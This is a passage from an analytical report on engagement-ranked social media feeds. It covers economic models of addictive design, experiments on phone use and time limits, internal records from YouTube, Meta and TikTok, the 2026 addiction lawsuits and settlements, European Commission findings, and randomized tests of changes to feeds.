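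Raising p can also benefit users, since videos that are hard to stop watching may be more enjoyable. Suppose v = 1.5 + p, with the other values as before. As p rises from 0 to 0.68, sessions grow from 10 videos to about 12 and utility rises from 5 to about 9.7. Beyond that point utility falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 24 videos. As in the shared-budget examples, utility rises with the proxy at first and then falls.

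Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed is worse for users than the best available one, it must have either higher moreishness or a longer span with lower value. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would do. They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, every value lies within 0.02 of 1.5, and the best feed produces sessions of ten videos, then the most engaging feed lowers the user's utility by less than 0.5, from about 5.

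A platform could survey people after their sessions to find out which situation it is in. If satisfaction falls as the longest sessions get longer, p is probably high relative to q.

The right remedy also depends on the content. The model treats a break reminder as an item with little value and little moreishness that hardly reduces the user's appetite for more. Suppose one item in ten is a reminder with no value, a p of 0 and a q of 0.99. In the feed where p is 0.8, this raises utility from 1 to about 1.3. In the feed where p is 0, the reminders have no benefit and lower utility from 5 to about 3.8.

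### Rival platforms and scarce attention

*Addictive Platforms* (Ichihashi and Kim, 2022) finds that competition between platforms can harm users, even though users who dislike a feed can switch to a competitor. In the model, each platform chooses how addictive to be. Greater addictiveness lowers the value of joining a platform but raises the value of each additional minute spent on it. Features such as infinite scrolling and intrusive notifications may have this effect. Users prefer to join less addictive platforms, but those who join several spend more time on the more addictive ones.

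The platforms are free and earn revenue from attention. They first choose how addictive to be. The user then decides which to join and how to divide a limited amount of attention among them, giving up other uses of that time.

Competition has two opposing effects on how addictive platforms are. Users can switch to a rival, so a platform that is too addictive loses them altogether. But each platform also has a reason to become more addictive, to take users' time from its rivals.

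The balance depends on how scarce attention is. In one of Ichihashi and Kim's examples, a units of attention on a platform with addictiveness d are worth 1 − e^(−(a − d)) to the user, minus 0.5 per unit. Solving the model for three limits on total attention gives the following results, in arbitrary units.

| Attention limit | Addictiveness, one platform | User's gain, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's gain, two platforms |
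|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.151 | 0.070 | 0.112 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |

When the user's attention limit is 0.6, a monopolist has no reason to be addictive, because the user already spends all their attention on it. Two platforms still have a reason, because each wants a larger share of that attention. The user would gain 0.218 if neither platform were addictive, and competition reduces that gain by about half. When the limit is 1.0, a monopolist raises addictiveness until the user is barely willing to join, and competition keeps addictiveness lower.

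Competition therefore hurts users when platforms can gain time mainly from one another, and helps when time is plentiful. Harm becomes more likely as the number of platforms grows. Real feeds probably fall between these two cases, since participants in Goodman and colleagues' experiment spent the freed time partly on other apps and partly offline.

Ichihashi and Kim compare the first case to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from adding animals, but in their case users can refuse to join. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, competition makes platforms more addictive regardless of how much attention is available, and the platforms would earn more if they agreed on a limit.

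These results hold only if platforms can add features that make a service worse but keep people on it longer. If a feature makes the service better and also makes people want more of it, competition improves quality. The model cannot be used to tell which kind a real feature is, and it leaves out differences between users and the benefits of using the same service as one's friends.

A rival's addictiveness can also have a side benefit. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) considers an app that switches to very addictive content, which lengthens sessions but drives users away. A competing app may respond by showing fewer ads, and may even be used more than before.

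### Time limits and subscriptions

Some governments have considered limiting time directly. A bill that US Senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019 would have required a default limit of 30 minutes of social media a day. In Ichihashi and Kim's example, two platforms with no limit on attention choose an addictiveness of 0.307 and leave the user with no gain. Limiting total attention to 0.6 raises the user's gain to 0.112. The limit gives the platforms less reason to prolong total use, but they still compete over how the user divides their attention.

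A separate limit for each platform works better. If the user may spend at most 0.69 units on each, the amount they would choose if the service were not addictive, neither platform can gain time by becoming addictive. Addictiveness falls to zero and the user's gain rises to 0.307. But no individual in the model would adopt a limit voluntarily, because one person's limit doesn't change how platforms design their services, even though everyone would gain from a common limit.

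Subscriptions also remove a platform's reason to be addictive, because its revenue no longer depends on the time users spend. But users may pay more than the improvement is worth to them. With a limit of 1.0 and no cost of attention, the user gains 0.565 from two free, somewhat addictive platforms and 0.477 from two better ones that charge.

### Measuring the share of use that people would rather avoid

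Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment to estimate how much phone use results from self-control problems. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March and April 2020, through Facebook and Instagram ads that did not mention phone use, and followed them until late July. Participants installed an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was open. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day.

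Allcott and colleagues randomized two treatments independently. They offered a quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They also gave 60 percent of the participants a tool for setting daily limits on each app, but did not pay anyone to use it. New limits took effect the next day, and most people could not lift them immediately.

The bonus reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. After the payments ended, the bonus group used the apps 19 minutes less a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them less now reduces the desire to use them later. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks, and 78 percent of the people with the tool still had binding limits in the final weeks. Allcott and colleagues take this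 as evidence of self-control problems, because people had chosen the limits for themselves in advance.

To calculate a long-run share from these results, they estimated how strongly people respond to a price. A price of $2.50 an hour reduced daily use by 56 minutes. The limits reduced it by 24.3 minutes in the first three weeks, which corresponds to a price of $1.09 an hour on a straight-line demand curve. They use this price as their measure of temptation, which is how much more an hour on the apps seems to be worth in the moment than it did in advance.

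Habits increase this effect. In the estimated model, an extra minute of use a day over three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day over the next three. In the long run, this raises the effect from 24.3 to 48 minutes a day, or 31 percent of use.

The 31 percent depends on several assumptions:

- The tool removes self-control problems completely. If it removes only some of them, the true share is higher.
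- Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and habits fade at a constant rate.
- Habits respond to limits in the same way as they respond to payments.

The last assumption is doubtful. The model predicts that the effect of the limits grows as habits weaken, but the effect shrank slightly over the 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues suggest that fading motivation may have outweighed the change in habits. They observed the 16 percent reduction, and the rest comes from the model.

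The sample was not representative of American adults, though weighting it to resemble them raised the estimate. The surveys also guided people through setting their limits, which probably made the tool more effective. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that short videos have become much more popular since 2020 and that the study included no one under 18. They also stress how much people differ, with self-control problems accounting for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 percent.

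The estimate covers entire apps, including web browsers, so it does not show how much of the excess comes from engagement ranking. A chronological feed might also keep people longer than they intended. About half of the time that the limits removed went to other phone apps, so not all of the 48 minutes would otherwise have gone to sleep or friends.

The experiment also showed that, when reminded of their recent use, people who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4 percent. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, errors that small would not let a platform go far past the point at which users should quit.

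### Whether users' choices show what they want

Someone who trusts revealed preference can accept much of this evidence, because people can form habits without making a mistake. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction, people take into account how using something today will change their wants tomorrow. They might use an app more over time because they have learned to find good videos or made friends there. The lasting effect of the bonus is consistent with this theory. Participants' behavior in the weeks before the bonus is harder to explain, because those who foresaw their habits should already have started cutting back. They correctly predicted that the effect would persist, but they reduced their use by only about 12 percent of the amount that fully forward-looking behavior would imply.

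The demand for limits is also open to question, because Carrera and colleagues showed in 2021 that people sometimes accept such restrictions by mistake or to please the experimenter. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept the limits for weeks, and that those who used the limits more reported more trouble with self-control. When they estimated temptation from how much people valued the bonus, a method that Carrera and colleagues favor, the estimate was larger.

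Even if the self-control problem is real, it may do people little harm. At the start, 42 percent of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and only 19 percent thought their phones made their lives worse. People with the tool would give up an average of $4.20, or 20 cents a day, to keep it for three weeks, and about 42 percent of them would give up nothing.

As in the 16-hour day, the estimated loss from going slightly past the best point is small. The first minute that temptation adds is worth almost as much as the time it takes, and the last falls short of that by $1.09 an hour, so the average shortfall is half that amount. Temptation adds 24.3 minutes a day, so the loss is about 22 cents a day, or $4.62 over three weeks. Across all American users, Allcott and colleagues put the loss at about $20.3 billion a year. They compare this with estimates that a single platform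 benefits users by $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

This is a good reason to doubt that most adults would be better off without these apps, but a weaker reason to dismiss the excess use, because the calculation leaves out any harm that builds up slowly and how habits add to the excess. The bonus raised an index of well-being by a small amount, 0.09 standard deviations, mainly by improving concentration. It did not significantly change happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression, but people in both treatment groups reported losing sleep to their phones less often.

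Users' choices can also be a poor guide to what benefits them for reasons unrelated to self-control. Someone may stay on a platform only because their friends are there, and those friends may be staying for the same reason. The 2026 brief cites work by Bursztyn and colleagues in which social media benefits users when only each user's own situation is considered, but the total effect is negative after counting the costs to non-users.

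The deepest disagreement is about whether users' reflective preferences or their choices in the moment better show what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the user's reflective preferences as their actual ones, and Allcott and colleagues likewise judge use by what people would have chosen in advance. But advance plans can also be wrong. Someone who planned to read a difficult novel in the evening and watched cooking videos instead may have misjudged how tired they would be.

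Allcott and colleagues suggest a more practical distinction between features that make people want to allow themselves more use in the future and features that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds can increase time on an app. Asking people to make binding choices in advance about a particular feature would help tell the two kinds apart, and would be a better guide than session length to whether p or q had risen.

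## Company records: what platforms aimed at and what they knew

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay. Real companies know more, because they have surveyed their users and tested their own time limits. They have also set targets for time spent. Whistleblowers, lawsuits and investor calls have made some of the records of this public.

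### YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommendations relied mainly on click-through rate, the share of people shown a video who click on it. Around 2011 and 2012, the company made watch time and session length its main targets. Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the change, which may both be true. One is that ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles and thumbnails, while people rarely keep watching a video that disappoints them. The other is that longer sessions bring in more revenue because they have room for more ads.

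In public, YouTube has stressed quality. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell 20 percent as soon as the company added watch time to its recommendations. He said YouTube accepted the loss because it expected viewers to get more value. But a company that expected longer sessions to bring in more advertising would also have accepted fewer views, so the drop doesn't show which motive mattered more.

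YouTube set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the level when it adopted the goal. John Doerr recounts in *Measure What Matters* (2018) that the company reached it that October. The goal included all viewing time equally, whether it replaced television or sleep.

Goodrow also described how YouTube tries to correct the proxy. The company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, counts only the time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and trains a model to predict the ratings that other viewers would give. Companies can therefore learn more about their users than how long they stay. But the ratings cover only the video, and a viewer who gives it five stars may still regret staying up to watch it. Gamba and colleagues consider it unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction or favors videos that people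 don't value in retrospect.

### Targets for time at Facebook and Instagram

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, testified in February 2026 in a Los Angeles trial over addictive design. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, both were asked whether the companies had deliberately tried to increase the time people spent on their platforms. The plaintiff's lawyers showed jurors emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Zuckerberg outlined goals to raise that time by double-digit percentages. He said Meta used to have such goals but had changed its approach.

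In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's product teams would aim for "meaningful social interactions", mostly among friends and family, and that he expected time on Facebook to fall. Three weeks later he told investors that Facebook had already reduced time spent by about 50 million hours a day, or 5 percent, in the last quarter of 2017, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That is about two minutes a day for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. The drop is evidence that a change in ranking can alter how long people stay, though it came before the January announcement and so doesn't measure the effect of the new goal.

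Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave a large set of internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal*, which reported in 2021 that staff had also hoped to reverse a decline in comments and original posts. The new score, which replaced another measure of engagement, gave comments and reshares large weights, and employees later warned that it favored angry posts.

Meta may also have kept time spent as a target. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence*, a summary of the evidence in the Los Angeles case, reports that Instagram set a daily engagement target of 40 minutes per user in 2023 and planned to raise it to 46 by 2026. The increase is 15 percent, or about 36 hours a year for each user. The newspaper got these numbers from another outlet, which drew them from court filings, and a planning target can be a forecast as much as an instruction to engineers. If the numbers are accurate,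 they are hard to reconcile with the idea that Meta had abandoned such goals.

Meta has said on investor calls that better recommendations increase the time people spend on its apps. Zuckerberg said in July 2025 that improvements to recommendations had raised time on Facebook by 5 percent and on Instagram by 6 percent in one quarter. In October he credited them with another 5 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Threads, Meta's rival to X. In January 2026 the company reported that Americans were watching over 30 percent more Reels, Instagram's short videos, than a year earlier, though that figure includes growth from all causes, not just ranking.

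For someone who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram, 6 percent is 2.4 minutes. Meta gave these figures to investors who wanted growth, and it didn't publish its methods. But it runs A/B tests constantly, and misleading investors is illegal, so the figures are fairly good evidence for the first two links of the argument, that ranking raises engagement and that it takes up more of users' time. They don't show where the added minutes came from.

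### What companies recorded about sleep and relationships

The best-known remark by an executive about displacement came from Netflix, which then sold no advertising. In April 2017 its chief executive, Reed Hastings, told investors that people who get hooked on a show stay up late, and that "we're competing with sleep, on the margin". He was describing how much room Netflix had to grow, and he offered no data on sleep. Unlike the subscription platforms in Ichihashi and Kim's model, Netflix still has some reason to want more viewing, because subscribers who rarely watch are more likely to cancel.

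Facebook asked its users how using the platform affected other parts of their lives. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2021 that, in the company's internal research, about one user in eight described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook researchers had already published a much lower figure. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed about 20,000 American users and estimated that at most 3.1 percent both had trouble controlling their use and felt that Facebook harmed their lives.

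At least part of the gap comes from the definitions. Facebook replied to the newspaper that problematic use is not the same as addiction. Both figures also depend on what users believe causes their problems, and someone who sleeps badly may blame a phone habit that began with insomnia. Either figure would mean that serious losses fall on a minority, which fits Allcott and colleagues' finding that some people lose a few minutes a day to self-control problems and others lose well over an hour.

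The research on Instagram is better known, but much of it concerns body image rather than time. Hindustan Times describes a March 2020 presentation in which 32 percent of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. In a survey of more than 50,000 people in ten countries, 48 percent of teenage girls said they often or always compared their appearance with that of others on the app. This harm could occur in a ten-minute session that displaced no other activity. The research does address time in one place, where researchers wrote that teenagers described their use in "an addict's narrative", wishing they could spend less time on the app but unable to stop.

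Meta responded in 2021 that some of the studies had as few as 40 participants. It also said that on 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, more of the teenage girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram helped than said it hurt. This is a fair reply to the claim that Instagram harms most girls, but it doesn't address the girls who wanted to stop using it and couldn't.

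Meta also ran an experiment. In 2020 its researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen to study people who stopped using Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. According to a filing by US school districts that became public in November 2025, those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the result. Meta said that it ended the project because the method was flawed, and that participants' answers reflected what they already believed about the company. This objection is reasonable because participants know they have given up the app, and it also applies to outside studies of the same kind.

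### TikTok's documents and its time limit

Fourteen US attorneys general sued TikTok in October 2024. Kentucky Public Radio was able to copy the text behind faulty redactions in Kentucky's complaint, and NPR published excerpts. The excerpts included a statement from TikTok's own research that compulsive use interferes with sleep, work or school, and connecting with loved ones. In another excerpt, an unnamed executive urged colleagues to think about what the algorithm's pull on children might mean for "other opportunities", including sleep, eating, moving around the room and looking someone in the eye.

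These are almost exactly the theory's omitted goods, so TikTok's staff had thought about displacement. But NPR's excerpts don't include a sample size or a number of minutes. The statement about research could be based on TikTok's own data or on outside studies.

The records on time limits are more informative because TikTok measured the effect of its time-limit tool. By default, the tool prompts teenagers after 60 minutes of use a day, and they can enter a passcode to continue. In TikTok's tests, average daily use fell 1.4 percent, from about 108.5 minutes to about 107. One project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent. The company planned to judge the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust.

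The reduction was far smaller than the 16 percent in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, where adults set their own limits in advance and most could not lift them immediately. The teenagers in TikTok's test had not asked for a limit and could dismiss it immediately. Under a revealed-preference interpretation, they wanted to keep watching. Kleinberg and colleagues' model offers another explanation, that the prompt appeared when they were acting on impulse. The test can't distinguish between the two because TikTok didn't ask the teenagers beforehand how long they wanted to watch.

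TikTok said the lawsuit cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context, and it cited the default limit as one of its voluntary protections for teenagers.

Meta had a similar result for parental controls. Project MYST, which it conducted with the University of Chicago and never published, surveyed 1,000 teenagers and their parents. According to Hindustan Times, the survey found that time limits, supervision and restricted access had little measurable impact on teenagers' compulsive use, and that children who had experienced family instability or bullying were especially prone to it. Mosseri testified that he remembered nothing about the project except its name. A survey is a weak test of whether limits work, because parents are more likely to impose them on children who already overuse their phones, which could hide a real benefit.

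### The Los Angeles verdict

The trial at which Zuckerberg and Mosseri testified ended in March 2026 with the first jury verdict on claims of social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named Kaley, testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 and had spent whole days on social media. She blamed the apps for contributing to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a preoccupation with imagined flaws in one's appearance.

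The jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. It awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube. On that split, Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. CBS News reports that the jurors deliberated for nine days and were not unanimous.

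Meta responded that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The companies argued at trial that Kaley's family history, her difficulties at home and school, and her learning disabilities mattered more than their platforms, which she had turned to in order to cope. Google added that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site.

MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had let the verdict stand and refused to order a new trial. Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), and were to present their arguments in later filings. The outcome may depend largely on Section 230, part of a 1996 US law that protects internet companies from liability for what other people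 post. Kaley's lawyers tried to avoid it by focusing on design features such as autoplay. An appeals court could overturn the verdict under Section 230 without disagreeing with the jury about what happened to Kaley.

The jury decided that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming one person, Kaley. Under California law, a substantial factor has to be more than trivial but need not be the only or largest cause, so the verdict is compatible with the companies' claim that other things in Kaley's life did more damage. The plaintiff has to show that the negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor, and nine of twelve jurors are enough for a verdict.

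It also doesn't separate the ranking from the rest of the product. Her lawyers criticized autoplay, notifications and the beauty filters that alter faces in photos. A filter can damage how someone sees herself without keeping her on the app longer, so the jury could have found harm even if displacement played no part.

One person's history also can't show the average effect. Suppose that a feed makes 50 out of 1,000 teenagers lose two hours of sleep a night and has no effect on the other 950. The average loss is six minutes. A lawyer looking for a plaintiff will choose one of the 50, and everything that plaintiff tells the court may be true. If all 1,000 teenagers lost two hours, the average would be twenty times as high, but the plaintiff's testimony would be the same. Nobody can observe how Kaley would have slept or felt in a childhood without Instagram, either.

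Internal documents have a similar problem, because lawyers search a company's files for the most damaging ones. Jurors in Los Angeles saw a message in which a Meta employee called Instagram "like a drug" and described staff as "basically pushers". In another, someone wrote that people were "binging on Instagram so much they can't feel the reward". Such messages are good evidence that employees were worried, which matters when a jury decides whether a company should have warned its users. They are very weak evidence about minutes of sleep, since the employees who wrote them may not have measured anything, and colleagues who disagreed may not have written it down. TikTok's figure of 1.5 minutes deserves more weight because it came from a test.

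### Settlements in the other American cases

A much larger case went to trial in August 2026. Hutchinson wrote in *Social Media Today* that 29 state attorneys general accused Meta of intentionally designing addictive systems while knowing that they put users at risk. *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026) cited projections that losing could cost the company more than $1 trillion. Meta settled on August 26, in the second week of the trial.

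Sources differ on the size of the settlement. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports a $17 billion settlement with 47 states. Gilfix and Gicqueau (2026), in *Elder Fraud Risk And Pleading Lessons From Meta Cases*, give a maximum of $16.68 billion for the claims of the 29 states. Daily Sabah's *Meta ordered to pay $25B over Facebook privacy deception* puts the total at $18 billion and says the deal also released Meta from claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that harvested Facebook users' data, so the settlement also covered claims unrelated to addictive design.

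Meta also agreed to make Facebook and Instagram safer for young people. Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026) reports that the agreement contributed to roughly $10 billion of legal expenses in the third quarter, when Meta's operating income fell 37 percent to $13 billion. These are large sums even for a company that earned about $60 billion in 2025, but they can't stand in for a finding of fact. A company facing a possible loss of $1 trillion might reasonably pay $17 billion even if it thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning. (The $25 billion penalty in the newspaper's headline concerns privacy and content moderation, and Meta plans to appeal it.)

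The second test case in Los Angeles ended the same way. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for habits they had developed as children. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. shortly before the trial and with K.D.B. during jury selection, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Snap, the company behind Snapchat and the last remaining defendant, settled on November 2, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

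Thousands of lawsuits remain, and the plaintiffs have not always won. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok (Curley, 2026, *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*).

### What the European Commission has found

The European Commission's findings on addictive design are all preliminary. The Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable steps to reduce them.

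The Commission announced its first such finding, on TikTok, in February 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had failed to assess how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalized recommender system could harm users. The Commission also preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. It thought TikTok's time-management tools were ineffective because they are easy to dismiss, a view consistent with the company's own test. It asked for changes to the basic design, including screen-time breaks at night. In *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely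 meritless".

In July the European Commission reached much the same preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. In *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), it criticizes Meta for disregarding information on how long minors use the apps at night. It proposes that Meta switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". If the Commission confirms this view, it can fine Meta up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion based on 2025 revenue.

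A third finding, in November, concerned the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who watch videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. The complaint is mainly about content, but it also concerns viewing time. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission believes the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's express choice to see less of something. One proposed remedy is to stop using viewing time as a signal. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

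The Commission based its findings on the companies' risk assessments and internal data, scientific studies and interviews with experts. It has to decide whether the companies assessed and reduced a risk, which doesn't require estimating how much sleep users lost. Lawyers disagree about whether the law extends this far. *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) argues that the Meta finding has a "contestable legal basis" and is better understood as a strategic and symbolic act. As of late November 2026, the Commission had not fined TikTok under the Act.

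The same law already requires TikTok to offer a feed without personalization. According to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026), a Commission official told Politico that only 0.2 percent of TikTok's users choose it. This figure is weak evidence that users prefer the personalized feed, because most people keep the default on any service, many may not know that the alternative exists, and a feed with no personalization is a poor substitute for one that ranks by something other than viewing time.

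Removing viewing time from a score can reorder a feed, as in the three-video example at the start. But it may not reduce how long users stay, because the videos they like and share may also be the ones that keep them watching. Randomized changes to the ranking can show whether it does.

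## Experiments that change the feed

A Chinese video app ran a campaign encouraging users to go to bed as a randomized experiment. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it raised the ranking scores of clips in which 28 celebrities told viewers it was late and they should sleep. The company wanted to look responsible and recognized that people who lose sleep to an app may eventually stop using it.

### The sleep-reminder experiment

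The company randomly assigned 10 percent of its registered users to the campaign and left the other 90 percent with the standard ranking. Luo and colleagues drew a sample of 200,000 people who had used the app on the first day, half from each group. The boost ran only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after one reminder appeared in their feed. It therefore added at most one video to the feed of someone who typically receives about 400 a day.

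In the campaign group, 18.48 percent of people received a reminder clip. The rest didn't, either because they weren't on the app at that hour or because the boosted clips still ranked too low. In the control group, 2.26 percent received one, because a few clips ranked high enough without the boost. The headline effects are averages over everyone assigned to the campaign, including those who received no clip. Luo and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who received a clip only because of the boost.

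| Measure | Average over everyone assigned | Estimate for people the boost reached |
|---|---|---|
| Total time in the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Time playing videos | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Time watching live streams | No significant change | No significant change |

The last column is roughly the average effect divided by 0.162, the difference in exposure between the groups. This calculation assumes that the campaign affected people only through the clips. The 92.85 percent also needs care because it is relative to the average late-night use of all users, about a third of whom never opened the app late at night. Relative to the average for those who did, the increase is about 60 percent, and it is even smaller if the heaviest late-night users were the most likely to receive a clip.

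For a typical user who spends 1.8 hours a day in the app, 2.18 percent is a little over two minutes. The company kept its summary statistics confidential, so outsiders can't convert the late-night increase into minutes.

The 68,520 people who never used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the experiment served as a placebo group, since the boost could not have reached them. About 1.8 percent of them in each group received a clip, and their total use did not differ significantly between the groups. But the campaign itself could have changed who stayed up, so Luo and colleagues repeated the check with people who had not used the app at night in the week before. Total use again did not change, and late-night use fell by about 2 percent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The reminders may have worked as intended on a few people who rarely stayed up late.

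The effects continued after the campaign ended. In a week-by-week analysis, late-night use was 13.8 percent higher during the campaign, 6.9 percent higher the following week and still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use stayed 0.8 to 1 percent higher for six weeks, though these estimates are less certain. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

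### How a bedtime message could make a feed more engaging

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed those users celebrity videos, so it collected little evidence that could correct the estimate. Retraining also has costs, so a small amount of new evidence may not change the ranking. The campaign put celebrity clips into feeds where they would not otherwise have appeared, and users' responses gave the system enough evidence to update.

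In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit a user best, λ is the share the feed delivers, and the quality of the match is

1 − (θ − λ)²

Suppose θ is 0.5 but the system estimates it at 0.3 and sets λ to 0.3, so the quality of the match is 0.96. The system forms a new estimate by taking a weighted average of its old one and the value from the data, and it changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than 0.05. Routine data are thin and get a weight of 0.1, which moves the estimate to 0.32, so the feed stays the same. Data from the campaign get a weight of 0.5, which moves the estimate to 0.4. The system then changes the feed, and the quality of the match rises to 0.99 and stays there after the boost ends.

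The mix of videos shifted in a way that fits this account. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity content in fans' feeds tended to gain the most. Games rose from 3.92 to about 4.07 percent of recommended videos, while the shares of books and current affairs fell. These shifts continued over the next eight weeks. In almost every category, people also became more likely to watch recommended videos, which Luo and colleagues interpret as a sign that the system was matching videos to users better.

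Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The model predicts the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant. The clips may also have advertised the app. Luo and colleagues can't fully exclude this, though they point out that a stronger attachment to the app should also have increased live-stream viewing. Habit could explain some of the persistence, since people who stay up late for a week may keep doing so, but it would not explain the new mix of videos.

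Luo and colleagues did not measure sleep or well-being, and they leave the effect on users' welfare open. If the matching improved, users benefited by getting videos they liked more. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the change could have raised the value of each video, the number of videos people wanted to watch, or the pull of the next video after they had seen enough. All three can increase time in the app, but only the last is plainly bad for users.

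### Replacing ranking with a chronological feed

The bedtime campaign altered one video in a ranked feed, but a more drastic experiment replaced the ranking altogether. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed with the newest posts first during the 2020 US election. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that average time fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over the following three months.

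This is strong evidence for the first two steps of the argument, that ranking raises engagement and takes more of people's time. Cunningham and colleagues describe other experiments with similar results. In an earlier Facebook test, a partly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3 percent after ten days, and time was still falling when the test ended. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper found that they saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The full effect of ranking may therefore take months to appear, although these experiments were on different platforms and in different years.

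A chronological feed is a weak competitor. Most of these companies had already built their products around ranking, and users follow more accounts than they can keep up with. On Facebook, the chronological feed increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70 percent. A Tech Policy Press commentary argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative because people like its content less and leave. The missing six minutes may include both time users were glad to recover and time they would have enjoyed with a better feed, and the total does not show how much there was of each.

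Cunningham and colleagues note that the standard ranking includes many terms besides predicted engagement, and that "chronological" feeds usually keep some filters for quality and variety. The experiments therefore compare two whole products and don't isolate the effect of any single term, such as viewing time.

Guess and colleagues mainly studied political effects. They found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months, even though participants saw different posts and spent less time on the platforms. Those results don't show whether participants' sleep or friendships changed.

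In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. They randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. According to PsyPost (2026), 4,965 people took part and were paid to keep to their assigned feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved political opinions toward more conservative positions, while turning it off had no comparable effects.

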